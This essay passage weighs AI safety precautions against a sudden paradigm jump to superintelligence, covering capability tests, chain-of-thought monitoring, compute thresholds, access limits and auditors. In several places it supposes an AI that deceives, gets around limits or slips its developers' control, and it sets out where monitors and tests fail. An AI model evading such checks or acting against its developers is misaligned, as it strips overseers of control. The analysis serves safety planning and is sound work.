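The most serious objection is that if superintelligence comes early through a sudden jump, we may know no more about it than about a system 20 years away. Greenblatt, Delaney and Cotton-Barratt all say that work on an early arrival is easier to target, because we have a better idea of how the technology will work and who will build it. That is true if today's methods improve quickly, but it may not be if superintelligence comes from an idea that nobody has had yet.

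In Google DeepMind's safety plan, for example, Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, made up of precautions that developers could add to today's systems at short notice. Many of those precautions wouldn't suit a new paradigm. Hobbhahn's plan has the same weakness because it assumes the paradigm won't change. One of his main proposals is to check the reasoning that models write out as they work for signs of deception, but this wouldn't work on a system that didn't reason in words.

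We can add this to the earlier example, with early-focused work that cuts the risk by 0.5 points if arrival is early and 0.04 if it is late. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is 14%, with 10 points from steady progress and 4 from a jump:

- If the work is just as useful after a jump, it cuts the risk by 0.104 points on average, compared with 0.086 for late-focused work.
- If it is only a tenth as useful after a jump, it cuts the risk by 0.086 points, and its advantage disappears.

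The possibility of a jump makes early arrival more likely, but it only slightly strengthens the case for most of today's technical safety work. It gives more support to precautions that don't depend on how the AI works. For example, Shah and colleagues treat an AI system as an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and recording what it does. These precautions could apply to a system of any design, though a superintelligent one might get around the limits.

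### Tests that miss a jump

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, partly to find out when they need stronger precautions. This works only if the tests give enough warning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that companies rely on finding a precursor, a weaker ability that appears before the dangerous one. For example, an AI might learn to find individual software weaknesses before it could carry out a whole cyberattack on its own. If a test finds no precursor, the company assumes it can safely train a somewhat stronger model.

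Testing can fail as a safeguard if the tests are too far apart. Suppose a company tests its models each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold. The transformer was equivalent to about a 77-fold increase when it appeared. A similar jump today would take the company past three testing thresholds, at 4, 16 and 64 times the old level, before it had a system to test.

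More frequent tests would not help if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrived together. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this could happen if both had the same cause. We should expect this if AI's missing abilities share a hidden connection, since the idea that produced the precursor would also produce the dangerous ability.

A model can also seem to become more capable after its tests, without any new training. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one set of software weaknesses in the original test. When researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have the ability if the testers didn't know how to bring it out.

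Companies could reduce these problems by trying each new method in small, isolated systems first and by pausing large training runs to test the models. Neither precaution would reliably catch a method that looks unimpressive until it is used on a large scale. If the danger is that people will misuse a model, the company can test it after training and decide not to release it. But those tests may be too late for a model that would act against its developers, because the company could lose control of it during training or while using it internally.

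### Rules tied to computing power

Governments have used computing power to decide which AI systems to regulate, because training the most advanced models takes a huge number of chips, which are hard to hide. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing rules and found that they all count only the computing used to train a model, not the computing used to run it afterwards, although models can now improve their answers by thinking for longer.

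Better methods gradually make any fixed limit on computing less useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous system that needs 100 times the legal limit today would drop below it in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates, and in less than 14 months at the fastest. Regulators could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

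A new paradigm could suddenly make that impossible. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card would be enough, a regulator would have to watch millions of private computers. Barnett calls a paradigm that needs far less computing speculative, but thinks it could make the approach obsolete and would be almost impossible to reverse.

Limits on computing might still make such a discovery less likely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need computing power to develop and test new methods, so restricting it may slow them down. Restrictions should work best against methods found through large experiments, and worst against an idea from neuroscience that someone can test on a single GPU.

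Barnett also discusses restricting research, perhaps by keeping track of leading AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He notes that few people can currently make important advances, which would make a secret government project easier to notice. But monitoring would help little if the crucial idea came from someone who wasn't being watched, and restrictions would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research. Such measures would also seriously intrude on scientists who had done nothing wrong.

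### What would still help?

Some precautions would be useful however superintelligence arrived, while others depend on today's methods. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Precaution | If today's methods improve quickly | If an unknown method that needs few chips works suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at fixed steps in computing | Useful if the steps are small | Probably too late |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | Useful while the reasoning is honest and readable | Useless if the system doesn't reason in words |
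| Limits on computing for training | Cover the largest developers | Probably miss the system |
| Protecting models and research from theft | Useful | Useful if the discovery happens inside a well-protected company |
| Authority to stop a system, with a rehearsed procedure | Useful | Useful if officials find out in time |
| Fixing weaknesses in power grids, hospitals and banks | Useful | Useful whoever builds the system, but perhaps not enough |

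The measures in the last two rows take the longest to put in place, since they involve legislation, training and old equipment. They are also worth having because governments need to deal with ordinary cyberattacks and failures of less advanced AI.

Recent commitments by AI companies include a few of these precautions. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding".

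Even a simple step like hiring auditors takes three months, which is quick by government standards. If one of the six companies made a sudden breakthrough in 2027, auditors who already knew its staff and systems would help, provided the company told them about the breakthrough before using it. They could do nothing about a breakthrough at a company that hadn't signed, or in a small laboratory that nobody was auditing.

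Evaluators who work inside a company have a better chance of noticing a jump early, because its researchers can have an idea months before the company releases anything. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Byrnes estimates that a team of 100 might need less than four months to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, so evaluators who had to negotiate access and start from nothing could use up most of that time before reporting. Evaluators would therefore need permanent access, the right to see unusual experiments as well as finished models, and a direct line to someone with the power to stop the work.
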